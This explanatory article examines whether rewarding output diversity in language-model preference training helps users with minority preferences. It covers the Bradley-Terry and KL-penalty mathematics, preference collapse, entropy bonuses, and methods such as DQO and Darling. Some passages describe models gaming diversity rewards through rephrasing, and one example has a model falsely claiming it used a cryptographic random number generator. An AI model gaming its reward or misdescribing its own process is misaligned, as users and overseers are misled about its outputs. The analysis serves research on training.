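# Does Rewarding Output Diversity Serve Minority Preferences?

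## What diversity rewards and minority preferences are

A diversity reward, or diversity bonus, is a term in a language model's training objective that rewards variation among the model's outputs. Researchers have proposed such terms because models tuned on human preferences tend to give narrow answers, which usually suit the majority. A preference over answers is a minority preference if a smaller part of the relevant population holds it. More varied output may serve people with such preferences better, but this claim needs an argument, because a model can vary its answers in many ways that make no difference to them.

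Suppose that of every 100 people who ask a model "Give me a recipe for dinner tonight" without mentioning a diet, 95 eat meat and five are vegan (the figures are invented). A model that has learned what most people like will suggest something like roast chicken nearly every time. After its developers add a diversity bonus and train it again, its suggestions vary more and include chicken with lemon, chicken with thyme, a beef stew and, once in a while, a lentil curry. Whether the five vegans are better off depends on how often the model suggests the curry, whether it suggests it to them or to somebody else, and whether the recipe is vegan, since some lentil curries contain ghee, which is made from butter.

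### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers then tune the model towards responses that people judge desirable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three parts: fine-tuning on example answers, which teaches the question-and-answer format; fine-tuning on human preferences; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The distinction between majorities and minorities arises in the preference data.

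People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The usual fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the scores so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other. The developers then have the language model answer more prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

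At this point it helps to think of the language model as a policy, that is, a probability distribution over responses to a given prompt. Training on the score alone tends to push the policy towards text that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the same model as it stood before this step began. The standard objective is:

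$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy from which training starts, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the policy produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference policy to raise its score. The policy should score as high as it can on average while staying close to the reference policy.

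Not every developer follows this procedure exactly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, had no KL penalty.

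The score $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who is asking. If 95 of 100 raters prefer the chicken, the chicken gets the higher score for everybody. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this fits the model to an "average" human preference and treats the variation between people as noise. The effect can go well beyond averaging, because the objective can make the majority's answer far more common in the output than the majority is among people.

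A diversity bonus adds a term $\lambda D(\pi)$ to the objective, where $D$ measures variation in the policy's output and $\lambda$ sets the bonus's weight. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) motivates one such term with an imaginary survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage represents that public poorly. The paper's remedy is to put a separate weight on the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over responses. Other bonuses reward distance in meaning between responses. In either form, $D$ depends only on the outputs, so, like $r$, it does not represent who wanted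 what.

### How narrow the answers are

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and picked 100 for close study. The paper covers more than 70 models, 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 prompts 50 times, at sampling settings that allow plenty of randomness. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding (a numerical representation of the text) and measured how close the embeddings were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical sentences.

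Any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so a similarity of 0.8 is better judged against other answers to the same prompt than against answers to unrelated prompts, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used answers from 43 of the original models to pair responses to the same prompt that express plainly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original paper exceed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often, so the effect is real but considerably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

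Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the most famous example in the paper by Jiang and colleagues, which described the models' metaphors about time as clustering around two images, a river and a weaver. In the 43-model data, the river appears in 90% of responses and weaving in about 3%, alongside many other rare images. Because the models already produce rare answers at low probability, a bonus could make those answers more common. However, many of the rare images come from a few models that reply with a whole list of metaphors.

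These results don't show whether people's answers would be more varied, and the river is a very old human metaphor. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports Wenger and Kenett's finding that models' answers to standard creativity tests resemble one another substantially more than people's answers do. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the values that people and models favor. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among several answers to everyday prompts. The answers differed in whether they leaned towards religious and traditional values or secular ones, and in whether they stressed economic and physical security or self-expression. People's choices varied widely in every country, but the English answers of 21 models fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side, in a region that covers only 41%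 of the human preference scores.

Some of that gap may come from the method. People chose among answers written to differ, and each person saw only 20 of the 60 prompts, which by itself spreads out individual scores. A second result does not have this problem. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model, the set contained one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. More random sampling did not reliably widen the range of values either.

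The preference comparisons do not seem to explain all of this. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured similarity after each stage of post-training in four open models. They found that most of the convergence had appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, before any preference data was used. They then fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich, but the model still compared time to a river. They conclude that the favourites come from the original training on text and that later stages bring them out.

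Karouzos and colleagues put more weight on the fine-tuning data. One version of Olmo 3, trained on reasoning from just two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during fine-tuning on examples and another 4% during DPO. A version trained on broader data lost 38% and then 23%. On either account, a bonus added only at the preference stage faces a problem, because the reference policy is already narrow by then and the KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from it.

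### Four things called diversity

Much of the disagreement over diversity arises because the word covers at least four different things. The least demanding is different wording. A model can give the same roast chicken recipe as a chatty paragraph one day and a numbered list the next. Wording can become more varied while meaning becomes less so. On creative writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that varied wording scored 0.23 in the base model and 0.80 in a post-trained one, while varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern between models, with 18 current systems saying similar things in different words. It also found that successive releases from 2024 to 2026 repeat themselves more on most measures, yet differ more from one another.

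Responses differ in content when, for example, one suggests a beef stew instead of the chicken. Researchers call this semantic diversity and usually estimate it from distances between embeddings. The estimate is rough. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's judgements of whether two responses mean the same, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches the responses sentence by sentence. Even a perfect measure of meaning would count chicken and beef as different dinners, although a vegan can't eat either of them.

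Different viewpoints are differences of value or opinion, such as whether people should eat meat. How much variety one finds depends on where one looks. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish a single response that presents the whole range of reasonable views (Overton pluralism), a model that adopts a given perspective on request (steerable pluralism), and a model whose answers occur as often as they do in a given population (distributional pluralism). A model can gain one kind of pluralism while losing another. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Meta's older Llama 2 model on contested yes-or-no questions. The chat version's answers resembled one another more, but a single answer more often gave both sides. They also found that most of what had disappeared was unhelpful text. Comparing only whole answers would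 show a loss of diversity and miss that individual answers had become broader. Whether a list of views helps the people who hold the rarer ones, or is merely tokenistic, has to be tested separately.

The last sense, different users served, is a count of people rather than texts. Suppose the bonus raises the share of vegan recipes to 5%, the same as the share of users who are vegan. The mix of recipes now matches the population, but nothing in the prompt reveals who is asking, so each vegan gets a vegan recipe only one time in twenty, and 95% of the vegan recipes go to other users. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a starker case, in which one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of the same size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates matches the population as a whole perfectly but gets both groups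 badly wrong.

A vegan can write "vegan" in the prompt. The result then depends on steerability (the model's ability to adopt a stated perspective) and on how good its vegan recipes are. Rewarding diversity may do little to improve either. People also do not state every relevant preference, especially when they ask for advice or an explanation and cannot tell what the model has left out.

### Whose preference is in the minority

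Vegans are a minority defined by a preference. They may differ in age, income, religion and country, and a demographic minority may want the same dinner as everyone else. The two kinds of minority overlap often enough that people confuse them, and Jiang and colleagues observe that much existing work on serving diverse users relies on categories fixed in advance, such as demographics or cultural background. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that people with similar demographic backgrounds still differ in meaningful ways, and Zhang and colleagues found sizeable groups at every corner of their map of values within each of the five countries, so a model could have inferred rather little about a user from their country alone.

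People's preferences can also split along lines that don't match any visible group. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each item in a large set of model answers, and on many pairs the judges divided almost evenly. Reward models' scores agreed less with the average human rating on the answers that people disagreed about, which are the cases where the score matters most to a minority.

Being in the minority is relative to a prompt and to a population. A vegan who is in the minority on dinner may be in the majority on metaphors, and in a city full of vegans would be in the majority on dinner too. Wu and Bodhwani therefore insist that any claim to represent people must state whose preferences count. Minority votes in the data also don't always express a preference. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this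 is probably random error. A bonus that favors every rare response will favor mistakes as well as responses that a minority prefers.

### From bonus to benefit

Search engines and job sites faced a version of this problem before chatbots did. They rank their results, and the top few get most of the attention. Since 2018, fair-ranking researchers have studied how to divide this attention, which they call exposure, and who gains when the division changes. A chatbot is an extreme case because it usually shows one answer, and every other possible answer gets no attention. Unlike a job applicant, an answer doesn't benefit from being seen, so any gain has to go to the reader. Fair-ranking research still offers definitions and experiments for studying how varied output benefits someone, a step that language-model researchers tend to skip.

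For a diversity bonus to help the vegans, it first has to change the policy's output in ways that matter to vegans in particular. It may not, because a new way to season the chicken could earn the same reward as a vegan recipe. The vegan recipes then have to reach vegans often enough to matter over the many dinners they ask about. Finally, the recipes have to be ones vegans can cook and would choose by their own standards, which exclude ingredients such as ghee.

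## Why preference training favours the majority, and what an entropy bonus restores

Preference training can make a model almost always produce the answer that only a modest majority of raters prefer. A short derivation gives the size of this effect and of the entropy bonus that would cancel it.

### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Take a prompt with only two possible answers, $y$ and $y'$, and let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the two scores so that

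$$p=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

If 80% of raters prefer $y$, then $e^{r(y)}$ is four times $e^{r(y')}$. The policy that maximises the standard objective, KL penalty included, is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training takes each answer's probability under the reference policy and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Slocum and colleagues combine the two equations and get

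$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the majority's odds to a power between 10 and 100. Suppose the reference policy gives both answers the same probability and $\beta$ is 0.1. An 80/20 split among raters, or odds of 4 to 1, then becomes odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, about a million to one. With 95 meat-eaters and five vegans, the odds against the vegan dinner are $19^{10}$ to 1, about six trillion to one.

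The result extends to more than two answers if one set of scores can describe how people choose among all of them. Then $p$ becomes the share of people who like a given answer best. In the imaginary survey on income inequality, 55% of the public like the minimum wage best, but it would make up more than 99.99% of the output.

A better reward model would not remove this distortion. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that it remains even when the scores represent the raters' preferences perfectly. They call the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse. This problem is separate from the complaint that a single score averages over people, because optimisation can wipe out a 20% minority even when the score records it accurately.

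The smaller $\beta$ is, the more training amplifies a slim majority. A 51/49 split becomes about 60/40 at $\beta=0.1$ and 98/2 at $\beta=0.01$. With no penalty, the model always gives the 51% answer.

All these figures describe the policy that perfect training would reach. Real training stops earlier, which is one reason deployed models still occasionally produce rare answers. Xiao and colleagues grant that stopping early helps, but point out that the target is still biased and the model has only moved less far towards it.

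### Two jobs for one coefficient

Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward causes the loss and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports the second explanation, because a smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and increases the majority's advantage.

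The complaint about the penalty is still partly right, because $\beta$ controls both how sharply training favours high scores and how closely the policy must follow the reference. Setting $\beta=1$ brings the exponent $1/\beta$ down to 1, which keeps an 80/20 split at 80/20 if the reference policy favours neither answer. But if the reference policy already gives the majority's answer odds of 99 to 1, those odds are multiplied by the 4 to 1 odds from the preference split. The final odds are 396 to 1, and the minority's answer gets a quarter of one percent.

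How much the reference policy matters depends on the gap between the answers' scores. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) works this out for any pair of answers. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta=0.001$, a score difference of only 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times more likely. If two answers have the same score, their probability ratio stays the same as in the reference policy for any $\beta$. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same for a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. Reversing the KL divergence, which some developers have tried hoping to cover more answers, does not reliably help either.

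Preference training does not always favour the majority. If the reference policy is 99 times as likely to give the minority's answer as the majority's, then at $\beta=0.1$ the trained policy favours the majority's answer only when the majority is larger than about 61%. People in the minority do worst when the reference policy also favours the majority's answer, which may be common given the early narrowing that Karouzos et al. and Fortier et al. found.

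Later stages can narrow the output too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports a loss of diversity in a method where the model serves as its own teacher. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also reduces diversity, in a way that no formula for the optimal policy would reveal. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) built a toy problem with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct and equally rewarded. They gave the three correct outputs equal starting probabilities and used no KL penalty. In all five runs the policy collapsed onto one correct output, and which one varied from run to run.

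The cause is sampling. An output that comes up more often by chance gets a larger update, so it comes up more often in the next batch. A rare output may not come up at all, which leaves no example of it to reinforce. If the model draws eight responses to a prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears among them only about 8% of the time.

### Splitting the penalty

Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each of $\beta$'s two jobs its own coefficient. The KL divergence is a difference between two quantities:

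$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi).$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy produces text that is unlikely under the reference policy. Soft Preference Learning weights them separately:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}.$$

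Setting $\alpha=\beta$ recovers standard training, and adding a bonus $\lambda H(\pi)$ to the standard objective gives $\alpha=\beta+\lambda$. At $\alpha=1$ the exponent on $p$ disappears, and answers appear in proportion to the raters who prefer them, apart from the reference policy's remaining influence. That influence shrinks because the reference probability now has the exponent $\beta/\alpha$. If 20% of raters are in the minority, $\beta=0.1$, and the reference policy gives the majority's answer odds of 99 to 1, the trained policy gives it odds of $4\times 99^{0.1}$, or about 6.3 to 1. The minority's answer then makes up 13.6% of the output.

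The table gives the 80/20 case for several entropy weights, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.1.

| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Odds for the majority's answer, even reference | Minority's share, even reference | Minority's share, 99:1 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 32 to 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% | 13.6% |

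Most of the recovery comes when the entropy weight is more than double its standard value. Doubling the weight makes the minority's answer a thousand times more common, but it still appears in only one in a thousand responses.

Xiao and colleagues derived the same bonus by asking which regularisers, applied to the policy's own probabilities, would make its output match the raters' preferences. This led to a differential equation whose only solution, apart from terms that don't change the optimum, is $-\log\pi(y)$ with a weight of exactly 1. The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy, so in theory an entropy bonus is the right correction for the majority's inflated share.

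For a fixed $\beta$, the correction raises every probability in the standard policy to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescales the results. This flattens the distribution but keeps the answers in the same order, which limits how much it can help minorities. The most likely response doesn't change, so a developer who has the model give only that response would see no difference. Two answers that standard training makes equally rare also stay equally rare, even if one is the favourite of 20% of people and the other is a dull text that nobody much likes.

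### Entropy counts texts, not viewpoints

The two-answer example gives each view exactly one wording, but real views can be worded in many ways, and entropy treats each wording as a separate outcome. Slocum and colleagues don't state the consequence, but it follows from their formula.

Keep the 80/20 split and $\alpha=1$, with a reference policy that gives every text the same probability. Now let the majority's answer have ten phrasings, all equally good, and the minority's answer one. Any of the ten beats the minority's answer by 80 to 20, so each has a weight of 4 against the minority's 1. The minority's share is

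$$\frac{1}{10\times 4+1}=\frac{1}{41}\approx 2.4\%,$$

instead of one fifth. No rater has changed their mind. If the minority's answer had the ten phrasings and the majority's only one, the minority would get $10/14$, or 71%. In practice both views have countless phrasings, and nothing ties their number to how many people hold each view.

A suitable reference policy can remove this effect, but only if it has its full weight. Suppose it gives each view half its probability and spreads the majority's half evenly over the ten phrasings. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the ten small probabilities add up to one half, and the minority gets its 20%. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent of 0.1 nearly erases the difference between a reference probability of 5% and one of 50%. Each phrasing then counts for almost as much as the whole majority view would if it had only one phrasing, and the minority's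 share drops to about 3%. Lowering $\beta$ therefore reduces the influence of a biased reference, but it also makes the minority's share depend on the number of phrasings.

One could compute the entropy over stances instead of texts, or reward distance between embeddings, though both bring problems of their own.

In real language, the possible texts include nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied their bonus without a reference policy to constrain it, OPT-1.3B, a small older model from Meta, stopped producing readable sentences. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely word-pieces the model chooses among at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. The difference was much smaller for the larger Llama 2 model, at 7.15 compared with 5.48. Xiao and colleagues suggest that meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and that the reward model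 scores them unreliably.

Their fix restricts the bonus to text that resembles natural language. It brought the models' output 29% to 41% closer to the distribution implied by the reward model. But many phrasings of the same view resemble natural language, so the restriction doesn't correct for how many phrasings each view has.

### What the experiments measured

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. For general chat, they trained it on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They compared it with DPO at various sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature, the usual way to get more variety, flattens the distribution over each next word-piece separately, whereas Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole responses. They paired each of three diversity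 measures with each of three quality measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than plain temperature in all nine pairings, and a better trade-off than every sampling method they tried in six of the nine.

When prompted for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a family member, the DPO model kept giving the doctor the same name. Raising the temperature produced other names, but also strings that were not words. The new method, at twice the standard entropy weight, varied the stories with far less damage to the text.

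The same setting also produced more varied political stances than DPO. The researchers had each model respond 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", and used GPT-4o-mini to grade the responses from strong disagreement to strong agreement. They did not compare the spread of grades with any population's opinions, so the experiment does not show whether the wider range was representative.

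The mathematics results show that this kind of variety helps when somebody can collect many answers and check them. With 128 attempts at each hard problem in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model trained with Soft Preference Learning found a correct answer 58% of the time, against 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly raised temperature. On the easy problems, a single attempt succeeded 24% of the time, against 34% for DPO. A person who asks for a dinner recipe usually takes the first answer, and so is less likely to benefit. The gain also depends on the sampling rule. When both methods used one that discards unlikely next word-pieces, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems, while Soft Preference Learning did better on hard problems from MATH, a more difficult set.

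In a final test on factual multiple-choice questions, the method brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, while accuracy itself stayed similar. The experiments scored texts, checked sums and compared confidence with accuracy, but none measured whether the answers became more useful to any group of users, including people with minority preferences.

The mathematics gain came with an entropy weight of 1.1 times the standard value, and the stories used twice the standard value. By the formula, if the reference model favoured neither side, a 20% minority would still get only about one response in 300,000 at the lower weight and one in 1,000 at the higher. Slocum and colleagues tried weights up to 11 times the standard value, slightly above the weight that gives each group a proportional share. They found that the method works best at intermediate weights, because quality falls as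 $\alpha$ rises.

They suggest that one reason may be random error in HH-RLHF, the dataset with the 37% disagreement rate. If everyone truly prefers one answer but misjudges one comparison in five, the data split 80/20, and a proportional policy gives the worse answer a fifth of the time. Favouring the majority then cancels out these mistakes. The comparisons alone don't show whether a minority choice is an error or real disagreement, so somebody has to decide how to treat it.

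The formula suggests another likely reason. Suppose a bad text and a good text have equal scores, and the bad one is $10^{50}$ times less likely under the reference policy. At $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is only $10^5$ times less likely after training. Since bad texts are so much more numerous than good ones, that may not be enough to keep them out of the model's outputs.

### Entropy bonuses where answers can be right or wrong

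Most of the later evidence comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check every answer. Lochab and colleagues found that an entropy bonus raises the probability of both rare correct answers and wrong ones. In their toy problem, the probability of the 17 incorrect outputs grew steadily with the size of the bonus. This is expected because a bonus of weight $\tau$ makes each wrong answer $e^{-1/\tau}$ times as likely as a right one. The paper's theorem that a small enough bonus gives wrong answers zero probability can't be strictly correct, although the probability may be negligible when there are few wrong answers.

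On competition mathematics, the best of four entropy bonus sizes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts from 81.9% to 82.0%. The smallest bonus lowered it to 80.3%. Across the benchmarks, the bonus also made correct solutions less varied, lowering their diversity score from 0.182 to 0.154.

Lochab and colleagues point out another problem, this one in the training itself. Their algorithm learns from differences in reward among the responses to one prompt. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, their rewards don't differ, so the bonus alone determines the update. Their alternative rewards evenness only among correct answers, and it raised both accuracy over 64 attempts and the variety of correct solutions.

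The benefit of an entropy bonus also depends on the task. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, counted the distinct correct solutions to problems in four tasks and measured how a bonus changed success within eight attempts. Success fell by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had 1.5 solutions on average, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which had 3.7. It rose by 1.0% on a number game with 6.5 solutions and by 3.4% on a harder version with 15.7. The results were better on tasks with more solutions, but four tasks are limited evidence for this pattern.

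The same mechanism applies to dinner recipes and political questions, because an entropy bonus contains no information about which rare answers are worth having. The numbers do not transfer, because the bonuses in these studies are far smaller than those Slocum and colleagues use and the rewards are on a different scale. For a vegan, the relevant number is how many of the dinners the model is likely to suggest are vegan. That may be small even though an open-ended question has a great many acceptable answers, so Gai and colleagues' pattern is less encouraging here than it might seem.

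"Entropy bonus" also covers more than one thing. In their theoretical analysis, Gai and colleagues use the name for a reward of $-\gamma\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, which pays for texts that the reference policy finds unlikely. Combined with the usual KL penalty, it gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

This weakens the pull of the reference policy but leaves the exponent $1/\beta$ on the scores unchanged. In the 80/20 case with an even reference, the odds against the minority answer are still a million to one. A bonus of this form can recover neglected correct solutions, which all have the same reward, but not an answer that lost because fewer people preferred it.

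The remedies that work best in mathematics share this difficulty, since they spread probability only over answers known to be good. GX-Chen and colleagues extend the idea to tasks without a checker by counting a response as good if its score passes a threshold, for instance a high percentile of the sampled scores. They then adjust the rewards to make all responses above the threshold equally likely. A minority's answer that passed would become much more likely. But a recipe that only five people in a hundred would choose scores low when the scoring is fitted to everyone, so the threshold may exclude it.

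## Rewards for semantic difference, and how models exploit them

An entropy bonus counts every new wording as a new outcome, so a model can earn it by rephrasing the same chicken recipe. Several research groups have therefore tried to reward differences in meaning. Their methods sample several answers to each prompt, compare them, and give more reward to those that differ from the rest. Most build on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that already samples answers in groups and makes those that score above their group's average more likely. The methods vary mainly in how they measure difference and how they keep the model from producing useless differences.

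### DQO: the volume between answers

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) introduces DQO, short for Diversity Quality Optimization. For each prompt the model writes $k$ responses, usually four. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of length one, and the similarities between all pairs of vectors form a matrix $L$. The diversity score is the determinant of $L$, and the training objective adds its logarithm to the quality scores:

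$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i)+\lambda\log\det L(y_1,\dots,y_k)\Big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the embeddings. It is zero if any response exactly repeats another. For two responses with similarity $s$, it is $1-s^2$.

The logarithm of a number near zero is hugely negative, which made training unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each diagonal entry of $L$, which keeps the score within bounds. They also credit each response only with what it adds to the set:

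$$\log\frac{\det\big(L(y_1,\dots,y_k)+I\big)}{\det\big(L(y_{-i})+I\big)}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $y_{-i}$ is the set without response $i$. The credit always lies between 0 and $\log(1+k)$.

A simpler score would be the average distance between pairs of responses, but a model can maximize that with very few ideas. Suppose a model gives recipe A twice and recipe B twice, and the two recipes have a similarity of 0.1. If distance is one minus similarity, the six pairs have an average distance of 0.6. Four different recipes, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the others, have an average distance of only 0.5, so the repeated recipes score higher. The determinant is 0 for the repeated recipes and 0.31 for the four different ones.

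Chen and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then sampled 100 answers. With a quality reward alone, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. With average pairwise distance as the diversity score, it mostly recommended New Orleans (48) and Asheville (37), and the remaining answers were Budapest and Barcelona. With the determinant, it recommended 11 cities, most often Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22) and New Orleans (19).

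The answers became clearly more varied, naming eleven cities instead of two. But Tokyo fell from 97 recommendations to one, and nearly half the answers now named Budapest. The diversity score didn't account for anyone's travel preferences, so the new favourites weren't necessarily places that people who didn't want to visit Tokyo would have chosen.

The gains are smaller on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to follow instructions, summarize news, write short stories and solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On instruction following, the average reward rose from 5.65 to 5.92 for a single response and from 8.39 to 8.74 for the best of ten. On GSM8K, accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 76.8% to 76.3%, but success within ten attempts rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. A rival method with an entropy term did slightly better within ten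 attempts, at 92.6%.

Although DQO rewards variety in meaning, most of the diversity measures in the paper count shared words and phrases. The main exceptions are a language model acting as judge and a small human study. In the study, people rated which of two models gave more diverse answers to 18 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.66 in DQO's favour, so people noticed a moderate difference.

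### Darling: counting different ideas

Darling, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), replaces the distance with a yes-or-no judgement. It uses a classifier, trained on human-labelled pairs of responses, to determine whether two responses say essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it. For example, suppose two of four programming jokes play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two are unlike any of the rest. The two "bug" jokes each score 2/3, because each differs from two of the other three, and the other two jokes each score 3/3.

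Darling then multiplies this share, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the quality score:

$$r_{\text{Darling}}(x,y_i)=r(x,y_i)\times \mathrm{Norm}\big(\mathrm{Div}(y_i)\big)$$

Li and colleagues multiply the two scores because the scores are on different scales, so one could dominate a plain sum. Adding the scores after putting them on a common scale worked nearly as well.

They trained two of Meta's Llama models on 10,000 real chat prompts. NoveltyBench counts how many distinct answers a model gives to the same prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average was 5.28 before training, 2.08 after ordinary GRPO and 5.49 after Darling. Both methods raised quality. In a standard comparison against an older GPT-4 model, the win rate went from 31.9% before training to 48.7% with GRPO and 55.2% with Darling. So, at least on this measure, training can avoid the usual loss of variety without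 lowering quality.

The measure deserves some caution because Darling's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the NoveltyBench classifier that later counted the distinct answers. Darling's classifier agreed with people on only 78% of held-out pairs, though GPT-4o did worse. The paper's examples also show how loose the standard for "different" can be. Asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, the original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon all four times. After training with Darling, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, and Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. Asked to pick a number, the trained model chose 53 in two of four tries. Both times it added that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model without tools can't run.

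### MODA: distance to the nearest alternative

MODA, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), trains one model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles. The role instructions are only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, and training determines how the roles differ. Each answer earns a diversity reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five, so an answer that duplicates another earns nothing for diversity, however far it is from the rest.

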